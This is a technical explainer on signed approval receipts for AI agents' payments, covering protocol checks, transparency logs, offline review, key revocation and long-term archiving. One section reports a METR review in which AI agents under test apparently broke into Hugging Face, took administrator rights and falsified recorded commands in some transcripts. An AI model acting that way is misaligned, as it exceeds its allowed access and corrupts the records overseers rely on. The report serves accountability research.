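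The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops AuthZEN, illustrates this with an agent that tries to pay a vendor more than a set limit. A manager approves the payment through the company's usual process, but it goes ahead only after the policy service checks the request again. The foundation's working group has adopted the profile as a draft, so it has more institutional support than EP, which is an individual submission.

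Under the profile, a thief can't use an approval just by copying its identifier, because the policy service must check that the approval applies to this requester, action and resource, and that nobody has revoked it. However, one approval can cover many later actions by design. McGuinness presents this as an advantage for agents that need many small permissions, and the approval in the profile's example is valid for four hours. A company using the profile for large wire transfers would need a policy that accepts each approval only once.

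The profile has a field for proof that the policy service can check. The service that handled the request typically signs this proof, and the profile doesn't require the approver's own signature. A company could presumably put an EP bundle in the field. IETF's *AuthZEN Token Issuance* (2026) specifies how an OAuth authorization server can consult the policy service before issuing a token.

### What the formal models prove

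EP comes with formal models written in two languages, TLA+ and Alloy. These are simplified mathematical descriptions of the protocol that software can check for violations of stated rules, and they cover an approval from request to use. According to Schrock, the models show that within the model nobody can use an approval twice, approve their own request, skip the approval or act on an incomplete set of signatures.

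A third model combines two approvals, revocation, single use and execution. Schrock checked it with Tamarin, a tool that looks for attacks on security protocols, and ten stated properties hold. Schrock also had Tamarin check two deliberately weakened versions. With the single-use step removed, it found a sequence in which one receipt releases an action twice. With the exact check of the approver registry removed, it found a sequence in which the gate relies on outdated or conflicting records. These failures are useful evidence that the two steps prevent these problems in the full model.

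The proofs assume that signatures are unbreakable. They don't cover how a passkey signs the context, the program that reads the bundle, arithmetic on amounts, or the accuracy of clocks, and they don't show that a payment network pays exactly once. "No self-approval" means that the initiator and the approver have different identifiers in the model, so two people could still conspire. The Tamarin model covers only the case where there are two approvers and both must sign. None of the models covers the software that a bank would install.

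The eleven checks have had little testing. Schrock added them in August 2026, a month after the outside developer's Rust verifier passed its tests, so that result doesn't cover them. Only one verifier implements them, and its 27 test cases come from the same project. The project's code for tying a bundle to a single grant simulates the indivisible update but doesn't include a permanent store, so a bank would have to build one and test it with simultaneous requests.

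## What can an outside reviewer establish afterwards?

In December, six months after the $2.4 million wire, the company and the bank appoint a reviewer. By then the operator has closed, so nobody can log in to the platform or ask its staff anything. The reviewer has a laptop with no network connection and a copy of the finished receipt. The receipt contains the signed approval and two parts that the bank's gate didn't have in June: the record of the approval's use, and proof that the receipt is in a transparency log. The reviewer also needs the public keys of the log and the directory, and should get them from somebody other than the party presenting the receipt.

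### The six offline steps

Schrock specifies six steps for this situation. For the wire, they are:

1. Recompute the digest of the action record and compare it with the stored one.
2. Recompute the digest of the context. Check that the context contains the action digest and the policy digest, that each context names a different approver, and that the context and the record of use contain the same random value for this approval attempt.
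3. Verify the controller's signature with the key in the directory entry, and check that the entry was valid at 17:21:05, when the platform issued the context.
4. Check that the agent isn't one of the approvers, that no approver appears twice, and that enough of them signed.
5. Check the proof that the receipt is in the log, and the log operator's signature.
6. Check that the signing time, 17:24:40, and the time of use, 17:25:02, both fall between 17:21:05 and 17:36:05.

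If every step passes, the reviewer knows that a key enrolled under the controller's name signed this exact order. The reviewer also has a record that the bank used the approval once, before it expired.

The gate's eleven checks cover more than these six steps, which don't compare the audience with the bank's own address. The reviewer has to do that separately. In step 4, the number of approvals required comes from the context, which the platform wrote. If version 12 of the policy called for two approvers and the platform wrote "1", the step would still pass with only one approval. The reviewer therefore has to check the policy itself for who was allowed to approve and how many approvers were required.

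Some questions remain open however carefully the reviewer checks the receipt:

| Question | Where an answer could come from |
|---|---|
| Is the controller's key still valid today? | A current copy of the directory, obtained online |
| Did somebody use the same approval in another system? | That system's own record of used approvals |
| Did the money move? | The bank's ledger |
| What did the controller's screen show? | Display evidence, if somebody kept it |
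| Did the controller understand the order? | Perhaps an interview, but no record |
| Did everybody else see the same log? | Witnesses, or checkpoints that other people saved |

A receipt still verifies offline if the company revoked the controller's key an hour after the payment. That is the right result for a reviewer checking whether the receipt was valid when the payment was made, but not for a gate, which must check whether it is valid now. Schrock forbids developers from describing an offline check as proof that a receipt is "currently valid". The reviewer's report should say that the receipt satisfied the policy and directory of 9 June.

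### A log of eight receipts

Step 5 relies on a Merkle tree, the structure that also lets a company reveal some fields of a receipt and hide others. Here each leaf is the digest of a whole receipt. Suppose the log has eight receipts, numbered 0 to 7, and the wire's receipt is number 7. Writing d₀ to d₇ for their digests, and H for SHA-256 with the leading 1 that marks a combined digest, the log operator computes:

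d₀₁ = H(d₀, d₁), d₂₃ = H(d₂, d₃), d₄₅ = H(d₄, d₅), d₆₇ = H(d₆, d₇)

d₀₋₃ = H(d₀₁, d₂₃), d₄₋₇ = H(d₄₅, d₆₇)

root = H(d₀₋₃, d₄₋₇)

To prove that the wire's receipt is in the log, the presenter supplies three digests: d₆, d₄₅ and d₀₋₃. The reviewer computes d₇ from the receipt and then works upward:

d₆₇ = H(d₆, d₇)

d₄₋₇ = H(d₄₅, d₆₇)

root = H(d₀₋₃, d₄₋₇)

If the result matches the root that the log operator signed, the receipt is in the log. The reviewer doesn't need to see the other seven receipts. Changing one digit of the amount would change d₇ and every digest above it, and a forger can't feasibly replace the three supplied digests with others that produce the same root. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues) gives an example proof of the same size, with three digests for the last of eight entries.

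Each time the log doubles, the proof grows by one digest. The log in Schrock's example has 90,210 entries, which is between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072), so the proof needs at most 17 digests. At 32 bytes each, they take up at most 544 bytes.

If the presenter supplies no digests, the calculation only checks whether the receipt's digest equals the root. A forger could then claim a log of 90,210 entries and give the receipt's own digest as the root. Schrock therefore requires verifiers to reject an empty list of digests unless the log has exactly one entry, and publishes two test cases for this rule.

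### The checkpoint inside the receipt

The root is evidence only if the log operator is committed to it. The operator therefore signs a checkpoint that records the log's root and number of entries at one moment. EP puts a copy of the checkpoint in each receipt, so the reviewer can complete step 5 with the log's public key even though the log no longer exists.

The checkpoint in Schrock's example doesn't include a time. The wire's receipt is at position 88,412, counting from zero, so 1,797 other entries followed before the operator signed the checkpoint. The reviewer can tell that the checkpoint came after the receipt, but not whether that was an hour later or in November. A dated copy of a checkpoint that the bank or an auditor saved in June would settle this, and is essential if somebody may have stolen the controller's key and backdated a signature.

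### Two histories from one log

In EP, the operator of the approval platform also runs the log. The company in the wire dispute suspects this operator, and a dishonest operator can keep two logs and sign both with the same key.

Suppose a thief has the controller's phone and PIN and is working with somebody at the operator. The company checks its log every evening for wires it doesn't recognize. The operator shows the bank a log with the wire's receipt at position 88,412, and shows the company another log with a harmless receipt at the same position. Birkholz and colleagues call this equivocation. Each log has its own root and checkpoint, and both signatures are valid. The bank's receipt passes all six offline steps, and the company notices nothing until the supplier complains.

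The bank and the company can expose conflicting histories of the log by comparing checkpoints. If two checkpoints cover the same 90,210 entries but have different roots, and both are signed with the log's key, anyone can see that somebody with that key signed two histories. If the checkpoints are for different sizes, the roots will differ even when the operator is honest. The operator then has to supply a consistency proof, a short list of digests showing that the longer log begins with the entire shorter one.

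The eight-entry log gives a simple example. Suppose an auditor saved the checkpoint when the log had four entries, so the saved root is d₀₋₃. The log now has eight. The operator supplies d₄₋₇, and the auditor computes

H(saved root, d₄₋₇)

and compares the result with the new root. If the operator has since changed any of the first four receipts, they don't match. Other sizes may need more digests, but the number grows as slowly as it does for proofs of inclusion.

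Most companies won't remember to compare checkpoints, so a log can have witnesses that do it routinely. Before signing a checkpoint, a witness must verify the operator's signature with a key it already has and check any required consistency proof from the last checkpoint it accepted. Schrock warns that a witness's signature is worthless as evidence if the witness didn't verify the operator's signature, because the log may never have produced that checkpoint. A bank that requires witness signatures then knows that the witnesses have followed the same version of the history that it has.

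Witnesses help only if they are independent. Schrock requires separate administration, separate custody of keys, and systems that don't fail together, so three witness programs on the operator's own servers count as none. The number of signatures that the bank demands matters too. With five witnesses and a requirement of three signatures, one dishonest witness is enough to support two histories:

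| | Witnesses who sign |
|---|---|
| History shown to the bank | 1, 2 and 3 |
| History shown to the company | 3, 4 and 5 |

Only witness 3 signed both histories. If the bank and the company each require four signatures, the two histories need eight in total. An honest witness signs only one history, so at least three of the five witnesses would have to cheat by signing both.

Even with honest witnesses, the bank can't tell whether it has the latest checkpoint or whether every receipt reached the log. EP recommends witnesses but doesn't generally require them, although operators that join its federation profile must exchange checkpoints. Step 5 checks only the operator's signature, so a bank that wants protection against a dishonest operator has to demand witness signatures and archive them with the receipt.

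### SCITT

Birkholz and colleagues describe a general architecture for such logs, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). It is a proposed standard with the consensus of the Internet Engineering Task Force, and has a much firmer status than any of the agent receipt formats. It was designed with software supply chains in mind, where a manufacturer might want a lasting record of who vouched for each component, but the log accepts statements about anything.

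An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service verifies the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to its log and returns a signed proof of inclusion. SCITT calls this proof a receipt, so a registered approval receipt would have a SCITT receipt attached. If the content is confidential, the issuer can register a digest instead. It can also register the same statement with several services. Each service must register its own policies in its log, so an auditor can repeat the registration checks using the rules in force at the time.

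SCITT leaves most of what matters in the wire dispute for others to settle. The service operator writes the registration policy, and the architecture doesn't prescribe how verifiers find issuers' keys or how issuers revoke them. Services must support inclusion proofs, but consistency proofs are optional, so a customer worried that a service might show different histories to different people should ask for them. Registration doesn't show that a statement is true, so a SCITT service could hold the controller's approval without anyone having checked that the controller was allowed to approve wires. The order of the log may also differ from the order in which issuers signed, unless the service's policy guarantees that they match.

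EP could supply the missing rules, since Schrock allows a receipt to be carried as a SCITT statement. Figuera found that, as of May 2026, no SCITT working group draft applied the architecture to AI agents' tool calls, so a company combining EP with SCITT would be relying on individual proposals.

### Missing receipts

A reviewer cannot tell from a valid receipt whether there were other actions that nobody recorded. The treasury agent might have sent five other wires without approval, and the reviewer could verify this receipt without learning of them.

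Some receipts exist but never reach the reviewer. Figuera points out that an inclusion proof shows that one entry is in the log, but not that a search returned every matching entry. If twenty receipts match and the log operator returns ten, all ten will verify. The omission may have an innocent cause, such as an incomplete search index or a search of the wrong log. Figuera lists three remedies. The log operator can sign a statement that the results are complete up to a given log size, the company can register every receipt in several independent logs, or the reviewer can download the whole log and search it.

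Downloading the whole log is the most dependable remedy, and it is practical at this scale. If each entry took ten kilobytes, a log of 90,210 entries would come to about 900 megabytes. The reviewer can recompute the root from the downloaded entries and compare it with a witnessed checkpoint. If the two match, no entry is missing from the download.

But the download can't contain an action that nobody logged. Four methods can help with that:

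| Method | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence numbers on requests | A request with no recorded outcome | Requests cut from the end of the list, and actions that never got a number |
| Signed refusals | That the controller said no | Refusals that the operator hid and the controller didn't keep |
| Reconciliation with the bank's ledger | Payments without receipts, and receipts without payments | Actions that don't pass through that bank |
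| Receipts signed by the receiving service | Calls that the agent or the operator left out of its own records | Services that issue no receipts, and receipts that never reached the log |

Sequence numbers work best if the company assigns them before the platform sees the request. Every number should then end in a used approval, a refusal or an expiry, and the reviewer can ask about any that doesn't. If the operator assigns the numbers, it can avoid numbering a request it wants to hide.

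In EP, the platform assembles the finished receipt only when an approval has been used, so a signed refusal never becomes a receipt. The company should therefore require the operator to log refusals, and the controller's phone should keep a copy.

For payments, reconciliation is the strongest of the four, because the bank must record every wire that leaves the account, regardless of what the agent or the operator did. Suppose the bank's ledger lists 240 wires above $100,000 for the year and the reviewer can match 238 of them to receipts. For each of the other two, either the wire bypassed the approval process or the receipt was lost. If an action needed a receipt and has no valid one, Schrock treats that as evidence that somebody bypassed the control. If a receipt has no matching payment, the reviewer should look for a cancelled or failed wire.

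The reviewer should also check payments that don't exceed the $100,000 threshold. An agent could send $2.4 million to the thief's account in 24 wires of exactly $100,000, and none would need a receipt. Adding up the ledger by beneficiary would reveal this.

Receipts from the receiving service, as in Sello, matter most where the company has no ledger of this kind to consult, such as when an agent reads files from an outside provider. Their main weakness is that a reviewer can't tell from an empty log whether the agent was idle or acted without calling a participating service.

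### What METR's reviewers received from OpenAI

A recent investigation shows how much an outside review can depend on the organization under review. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of investigation at OpenAI's offices on behalf of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems.

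OpenAI supplied the reviewers' two main sources. These were a copy of about 1.2 million entries from a software cache that the agents had used as a message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The reviewers had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, although they could ask for more data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers noted that the set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search and added most of the rest.

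The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them and tested their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. OpenAI stated that it had removed nothing from the transcripts, and the reviewers saw no sign of removals. But they found that agents had falsified some recorded commands in about 7% of the transcripts. They also couldn't rule out changes to the message board, because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the system that stored it.

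To test for missing records, the reviewers took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This resembles matching receipts to a ledger, except that both the messages and the transcripts came from OpenAI. The method is good for finding accidental gaps, but it wouldn't reveal an agent whose messages and transcript were both missing. A published account from Hugging Face, which was affected by the agents' actions, allowed a more independent check on one point. It said Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July, which agreed with the transcripts.

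Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI's openness and don't suggest that it hid anything. If an outsider had been saving signed checkpoints of OpenAI's logs since June, the reviewers could have used them to test copies of the logs for later changes without relying on OpenAI's word. The checkpoints wouldn't have exposed commands that agents falsified before the log recorded them.

### What somebody must have kept

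Most of the evidence in the wire dispute is outside the receipt, which contains only digests of it. A digest lets the reviewer confirm that a document is the right one, but can't bring back a document that somebody has deleted. The replay of decisions that Kaul and colleagues describe for AgentBound also fails if nobody kept the rules. Whatever logs the law obliges a company to keep, its contracts with the bank and the operator should cover these records:

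| Record | Who should keep it | What the reviewer can't establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of policy version 12 | Company and bank | Who had to approve the wire |
| Signed directory root from June, and the directory's public key | Company and bank | Whose key signed |
| Salt and account number | Company and bank | Which account the controller approved |
| Display template and displayed content | Company | What the screen should have shown |
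| Payment order as received | Bank, with a signed copy to the company | Whether somebody changed the order on its way to the bank |
| Authorization bundle | Bank | What the controller approved, if the operator never logged a receipt |
| Dated log checkpoints | Bank or auditor | Whether the operator rewrote the log |

The bank needs its own copy of the bundle because an operator that released the thief's order could fail to log the finished receipt.

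EP offers a companion file for tracking related records. It contains the digest of the complete receipt, the action digest, and the digests of up to 32 other documents. Signing it is optional, so the reviewer should treat it as an index and verify each document separately.

### Reviewing the disputed wire

With these records, the reviewer can proceed as follows:

1. Take the log key, the directory key and the policy from the bank's files from before the dispute, and compare them with the company's copies.
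2. Run the six offline steps. Then check the audience, the controller's role and the number of approvers.
3. Hash the supplier's account number with the salt, and do the same with the thief's. One of the results should match the digest in the action record.
4. Search the gateway's records and the bank's signed responses for the action digest. A match means that the record refers to exactly the order the controller signed.
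5. Search the same records for wire 8841. An altered order has a different digest, so a search by digest alone would never find it. Compare the two orders field by field.
6. Look up wire 8841 in the bank's ledger to see whether the bank paid it, how many times, and to which account.
7. Rebuild the approval screen from the template and the action record, and compare it with the content that the company kept.

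If the gateway in step 4 uses another receipt format, Schrock requires an agreed rule for translating between the formats. Without one, the reviewer must record the comparison as indeterminate and shouldn't report it as evidence of tampering.

The findings depend on how the records combine. The money went to the thief in every row of this table:

| What the controller signed | Order the bank received | Other evidence | Finding |
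|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, supplier's account | Thief's account | None needed | Somebody changed the order after the controller signed |
| Approval, supplier's account | Supplier's account | The ledger shows the thief's account | The change happened at the bank or in the payment network |
| Approval, thief's account | Thief's account | The kept display shows the thief's account | The account was wrong before the controller signed, so the invoice and the email need examining |
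| Approval, thief's account | Thief's account | The kept display shows the supplier's account | The approval software recorded one order as displayed and had the controller sign another |
| Refusal | Thief's account | No later approval | The payment went out against the controller's decision |
| Nothing that anyone can find | Thief's account | The log has receipts for the company's other wires | The payment bypassed approval, or somebody lost or withheld the receipt |

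Who kept each record affects how far the reviewer can trust the finding. In the third row, for example, if the operator supplied the display content, it could have shown the approver the supplier's account on the day, but archived a different display that accurately showed the false order.

The first row fits what the controller remembers, but doesn't identify who made the change. It could have been the operator, an intruder, or someone at the company with access to the bank channel. A signed record from the gateway would narrow this down. If the gateway passed on an order with the supplier's account, the change happened between the gateway and the bank. If the order already named the thief's account when it reached the gateway, the reviewer should look at the systems between the controller's phone and the gateway. In either case, the bank would have to explain why it paid, because a gate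 that compared the order with the signed action record would have refused.

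## What happens to old receipts when a key is stolen or retired?

When a company replaces a key on schedule, old receipts stay usable because only the approver has had the private key. After a theft, every signature from that key is open to question, including those dated before the theft.

Suppose the controller signs with a software key, and a thief copies it on 1 June. The company discovers the theft on 10 June and revokes the key. In July, the company questions a $900,000 payment that left its account on 15 May, and the bank produces an approval receipt with that date. The controller doesn't remember approving the payment. The controller may have approved it in May and forgotten, or it may have gone out without approval and somebody used the stolen key in June to create a backdated receipt.

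The signature doesn't show whether the controller signed the receipt in May or the thief signed it in June, because both signatures would be equally valid. The signed data includes a date, but anyone with the key can sign any date. The thief would choose 15 May because the directory lists the key as valid then. The log proof doesn't establish the date either, because the checkpoint in an EP receipt is undated.

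The digest of an earlier receipt in EP's context shows that the signature was made after that receipt, but the thief could copy such a digest from the May part of the log. To rule out backdating, the reviewer needs evidence that the signature existed by a certain date.

### Evidence that a signature already existed

A trusted timestamp provides this. IETF's *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (2001), usually called RFC 3161, describes a time-stamping authority, a third party that signs a digest together with the current time:

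token = Sign(authority's key, H(signed approval), time)

The authority receives only the digest, so it learns nothing about the payment. The digest must cover the controller's signature as well as the payment details. If the company timestamped only the payment order in May, the thief could add a signature to that order in June and the token would still match.

If the timestamp token for the $900,000 approval is dated 15 May, the signature existed before the theft, so the thief can't have made it. If the token is dated 20 June, the reviewer can't tell from it whether the thief forged the signature, since someone may have timestamped a genuine approval late.

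An earlier log checkpoint can also show that a receipt existed by a certain date. If the company's auditor saved a checkpoint on 20 May and the receipt is among the entries it covers, the receipt existed by then. The auditor's copy matters because the operator could put any date on its own copy.

A record of acceptance is good evidence of when an approval was made if somebody other than the bank has kept it. If the bank sent the company a signed response containing the approval's digest on 15 May, and the company's mail archive still has the response, the approval is older than the theft. A row in the bank's own database is weaker evidence because the bank could have added it in July.

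Schrock also allows forward-secure signatures, which ordinary passkeys don't produce. The signer regularly replaces the private key with one computed from it and deletes the old one, while the public key stays the same. Nobody can feasibly reverse the computation, so a thief who copies the key on 1 June can't forge signatures for May.

If the bank or the reviewer needs to know which came first and no such evidence exists, Schrock requires the verifier to return "indeterminate" and not rely on the receipt's date. That result is accurate for the $900,000 payment, but it doesn't decide who bears the loss. The company and the bank could agree beforehand that an approval above $100,000 counts only if it has an outside timestamp from the same day. This costs little and spares them an argument about the key.

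### Revocation by the log's clock

In Sello, Figuera's protocol for receipts signed by the service that an agent calls, a registry lists each revoked key with a revocation time, revoked_at. The verifier rejects any receipt signed with that key if it was logged at or after revoked_at, whatever date the service wrote in the receipt.

In Sello the bank signs, so suppose the thief copied the bank's key on 1 June and the bank noticed on 10 June. The result depends on which date the registry uses:

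| Receipt | Date in the receipt | Date the log added it | If revoked_at is 10 June | If revoked_at is 1 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 15 May | 15 May | Accept | Accept |
| Forged | 15 May | 5 June | Accept | Reject |
| Genuine | 5 June | 5 June | Accept | Reject |
| Forged | 15 May | 20 June | Reject | Reject |

The verifier accepts a forgery if the registry uses the later date, but the earlier date makes it reject a genuine receipt, which the bank would then have to replace. Figuera acknowledges that receipts logged between the theft and revoked_at are exposed. For payments, the registry should use the earliest plausible date of the theft, since accepting a forged receipt does more harm than replacing a genuine one. A service that submits its receipts in the background should do so promptly, because under either date the verifier will reject a genuine May receipt submitted on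 12 June.

Figuera believes that no current log or receipt protocol ties revocation to the log's time, though the idea has precedents. In 2001, RFC 3161 used an outside clock to keep signatures made before a revocation valid, and Sigstore uses its log's time to check expired certificates. The log's time is only as reliable as the log operator. A thief who steals the log's own key can backdate entries unless somebody outside has saved a checkpoint.

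### Acceptable then, unacceptable now

Schrock distinguishes whether a receipt was acceptable at the time from whether anyone may rely on it today. The second question rarely arises for a single payment, because the approval expires within minutes, but it often arises for mandates.

Suppose the controller signed a mandate on 15 May that lets the agent pay a list of suppliers until 30 September, and a timestamp proves the signing date. The thief copied the key on 1 June, and the company revoked it on 10 June. A reviewer should accept the payments made under the mandate in May. But if the agent presents the mandate again on 20 July, the bank must apply its current policy and check the key's current status. If the policy requires a currently valid key, the bank refuses the payment until the controller signs a new mandate.

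This may seem too strict, since the thief can't have written a mandate older than the theft. The bank and the company could agree to keep honoring such mandates. They should settle this in their contract, because revoking a key doesn't by itself show whether the company also wants to cancel everything signed with it.

Raising a signer's limit also doesn't validate earlier approvals. If the controller's limit was $1 million in May and the company raised it to $5 million in July, a $2.4 million approval from May is still invalid, even though the controller could now sign the same order.

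Verification software doesn't always report the two answers separately. Nutrient's *REVOKED_ BUT_ VALID_ IN_ THE_ PAST* describes a status for signatures whose certificate was valid at signing but has since been revoked. The software classes this status as indeterminate and shows a warning. A reviewer who sees only "indeterminate" might not realize that the software found the signature was good when it was made.

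### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, issued certificates for websites and "qualified" certificates for signing documents with the legal force of a handwritten signature. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report for the Dutch government, found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first rogue certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and revoked the rogue certificates it knew about, but it missed one for google.com, which somebody used to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 users, almost all in Iran.

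Investigators of the DigiNotar breach identified 531 rogue certificates but couldn't say whether the list was complete. The intruder had altered the logs, which were stored on the same servers that issued certificates. DigiNotar had no records of when staff had activated most of its signing keys. Its certificate software may have been able to issue a certificate with the same serial number and dates as an earlier genuine one.

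That last possibility ruled out a cutoff date. A certificate dated 2010 could have been forged in July 2011, so Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected authorities. According to CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*, Microsoft, Google and Mozilla stopped trusting all of DigiNotar's certificates. The company went bankrupt. Anyone who had signed a contract with one of its certificates in 2010 would have needed other evidence that the certificate was genuine, such as a dated copy held by someone else.

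A company's key directory could fail in the same way. An intruder who took control of the directory key could add a fake entry with any start date. The directory root that the bank saved in May would show which entries existed then.

### The Microsoft signing key, 2023

In 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged login tokens to read the email of US government officials. The group had obtained a key with which Microsoft signed tokens for consumer accounts, and a flaw in Microsoft's checks meant that business email also accepted tokens signed with that key. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), quoted in Help Net Security's *A “cascade” of errors let Chinese hackers into US government inboxes* (2024), found that the key and the flaw together gave access to "essentially any Exchange Online account".

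Nobody has established when the group took the key. Microsoft created it in 2016. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures* reports that the company stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021 after an outage. Duo reports that the operation may have begun that year, when the group compromised a Microsoft engineer's device. Microsoft first said that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. According to The Record, the board pressed Microsoft to correct this claim because the company had no proof of it. Microsoft updated its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) in March 2024.

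Microsoft invalidated the key, so systems that applied the change would refuse all tokens signed with it, whether by Microsoft or the group, and regardless of when. This did little harm to genuine users, who could log in again and get new tokens. The same response would do much more harm with approval receipts, because nobody can go back and approve a 2022 payment again. If a key was stolen at an unknown time between 2021 and 2023, two years of receipts would be in doubt unless they had outside timestamps.

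### DigiCert's CT2 log, 2020

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record website certificates. When a log receives a certificate, it returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), a promise to include the certificate. Browsers such as Chrome require SCTs from more than one log.

*CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (Rowley, 2020) announced on 3 May 2020 that an attacker had broken into the management software of a log run by DigiCert, a certificate authority. The attacker could have requested the log's signing key. DigiCert doubted this had happened, because the attacker was using the machines for other things and hadn't tried to hide. But it had no proof, so it chose to assume the key had been stolen.

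Rowley looked for the last tree head (the log's signed root, like a checkpoint) from before the break-in and suggested distrusting everything after it, from 5 p.m. on 2 May. This test was sound because it relied on whether an SCT's certificate was in a tree from before the break-in, not on the SCT's own date. DigiCert's *Moving forward* (2020) advised certificate authorities with later SCTs from CT2 to get replacements from another log. The cutoff was ambiguous by an hour, because DigiCert gave the time zone as MST in the discussion and MDT on its website.

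Chrome chose a later cutoff. In *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, O'Brien (2020) announced that SCTs in existing certificates would still count if they were dated before 00:00:40 UTC on 4 May, when the log stopped accepting entries. Chrome therefore counted about a day's worth of SCTs that a thief could have signed. A thief could also have backdated an SCT to April. O'Brien explained that users were still safe because each certificate also needed an SCT from another log in good standing. Rejecting CT2 completely would have broken millions of genuine certificates.

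O'Brien wrote that Chrome treats nearly all log failures alike because it can't tell accidents from attacks. *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2022) also set a cutoff date when DigiCert shut down an older log on schedule.

| Case | Start of the compromise | Items signed before | Items signed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 17 June 2011 | Lost all trust | Lost all trust |
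| Microsoft key | Unknown, perhaps 2021 | Invalid once Microsoft invalidated the key | The same |
| CT2 log | 2 May 2020 | Still counted, alongside another log | Counted in Chrome for about a day, then not at all |

Old items remained valid only in the CT2 case, where a second, independent log had also signed for each certificate. For large payments, the company could take the same precaution by sending the digest of each approval to two timestamp authorities with no common owner, or to one authority and a log run by someone else. Then one stolen key wouldn't be enough to backdate a receipt.

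### How verifiers learn of a revocation

A bank can learn that the controller's key is no longer good in several ways:

| Method | How it works | How long a stolen key still works after the company reports it | Can the bank check offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status list | The bank downloads a signed list of revoked keys at intervals | Until the next download | Yes, with the saved list |
| Live query | The bank asks a status service about each key | Seconds | No |
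| Short-lived key | The key's certificate soon expires and the approver must get a new one | Until the certificate expires | Yes |
| Signed revocation statement | The company signs a notice and sends it to everyone concerned | Until the notice arrives | Yes, once the bank has it |

The more a verifier relies on saved information, the longer a thief can use a stolen key. Sello lets an agent's owner keep a copy of the key registry for 24 hours, so a key may still work for up to a day after it is revoked. With short-lived keys, the approver must be online instead of the bank, because the approver has to get new certificates. That suits a controller who is already online to receive the request.

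EP has signed revocation statements that are easy to pass between systems and that anyone can check with a public key. But a missing statement doesn't prove that the key is still valid, because the person presenting a receipt has no reason to include a notice that would count against it. With a dated status list, the bank can at least see that the company hadn't revoked the key by that date. A company that sends revocation statements should also publish a signed list at fixed times, even when nothing has changed.

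A list of revoked items can't include forgeries that nobody has found. This is why the google.com certificate worked for weeks after DigiNotar had started revoking others. On 1 September, DigiNotar changed its status service, which effectively revoked all the remaining rogue certificates, according to Hoogstraaten and colleagues. A list of valid keys, such as EP's directory, is safer for this reason. But the bank needs a current copy of the directory, because the proof inside an old receipt comes from an old version.

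Companies often discover thefts late, so a status list from the minute of the payment may miss one that had already happened. For a reviewer, a list from a few weeks later is more informative. But a much later list may leave out the revoked certificate. *What does 'openssl ts -verify' verify exactly?*, a thread on the OpenSSL mailing list, points out that certificate authorities don't have to keep a revoked certificate on their lists after it expires. Somebody should therefore store a list from a month or so after each large payment with the receipt.

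The revocation list should also give the reason for each entry. Under RFC 3161, if a time-stamping authority retires a key for a harmless reason and records that reason, its earlier tokens remain valid. If somebody stole the key, or the authority gave no reason, a verifier can't rely on any of those tokens.

### Keeping receipts for decades

A timestamp also has a limited life, because the authority's certificate expires and its algorithms may weaken. The company can extend it by getting a new timestamp over the old one while the old one is still good. RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, describes two kinds of renewal. Writing T for a timestamp, H for the current hash function and H′ for its replacement:

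t₁ = T(H(approval))

t₂ = T(H(t₁))

t₃ = T(H′(approval, t₁, t₂))

The second line is enough when only the authority's signature is getting old. It proves that t₁ existed while people could still trust it, and the company doesn't need to access the approval. The third line is necessary when the hash function is weakening. Otherwise, somebody might find a different approval with the same digest under the old hash function, and every timestamp in the chain would match it too.

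If each certificate lasts ten years, keeping a receipt for 30 years takes at least two renewals. A company that misses a renewal can't make up for it later, because by then a forger could produce the same evidence. Renewal takes little work because one timestamp can cover all the receipts in an archive, using the hash tree described in RFC 4998.

European standards for electronic signatures arrange the same measures in levels:

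| Level | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| B | The signature and the signer's certificate |
| T | The above, with a trusted timestamp |
| LT | The above, with the certificates and revocation data needed to check it later |
| LTA | The above, with a further timestamp over everything, which the holder can renew |

The European formats include one for JSON, called JAdES, but EP receipts have their own layout, so software for those formats won't check them directly. A company can still follow the same steps, or put the receipt and its supporting files in a European-format package and seal the package.

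The LT level matters most if an issuer closes. For example, a reviewer who finds a DigiNotar certificate today can't check it with DigiNotar's status service. Alternatively, a third party can check the receipt while the evidence needed is still available. The IETF described a server that validates a signed document and issues its own signed statement of the result. That statement can outlast the original key. Later reviewers then have to trust the server's check, so the company should also archive the supporting files.

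The company should also keep the format's specification and a working copy of the verifier. Schrock's draft has been through at least 12 revisions, and drafts of this kind expire after six months, so a reviewer in 2036 may have trouble finding out which rules applied to a receipt from 2026.

### Post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could calculate a private key from its public key for the signature algorithms that EP uses today. Public keys are in the directory, so anyone with such a machine could sign as the controller and write any date. The effect would be the same as if every old key had been stolen at once. As with a stolen key, the defense is evidence that the signature existed before such a machine did.

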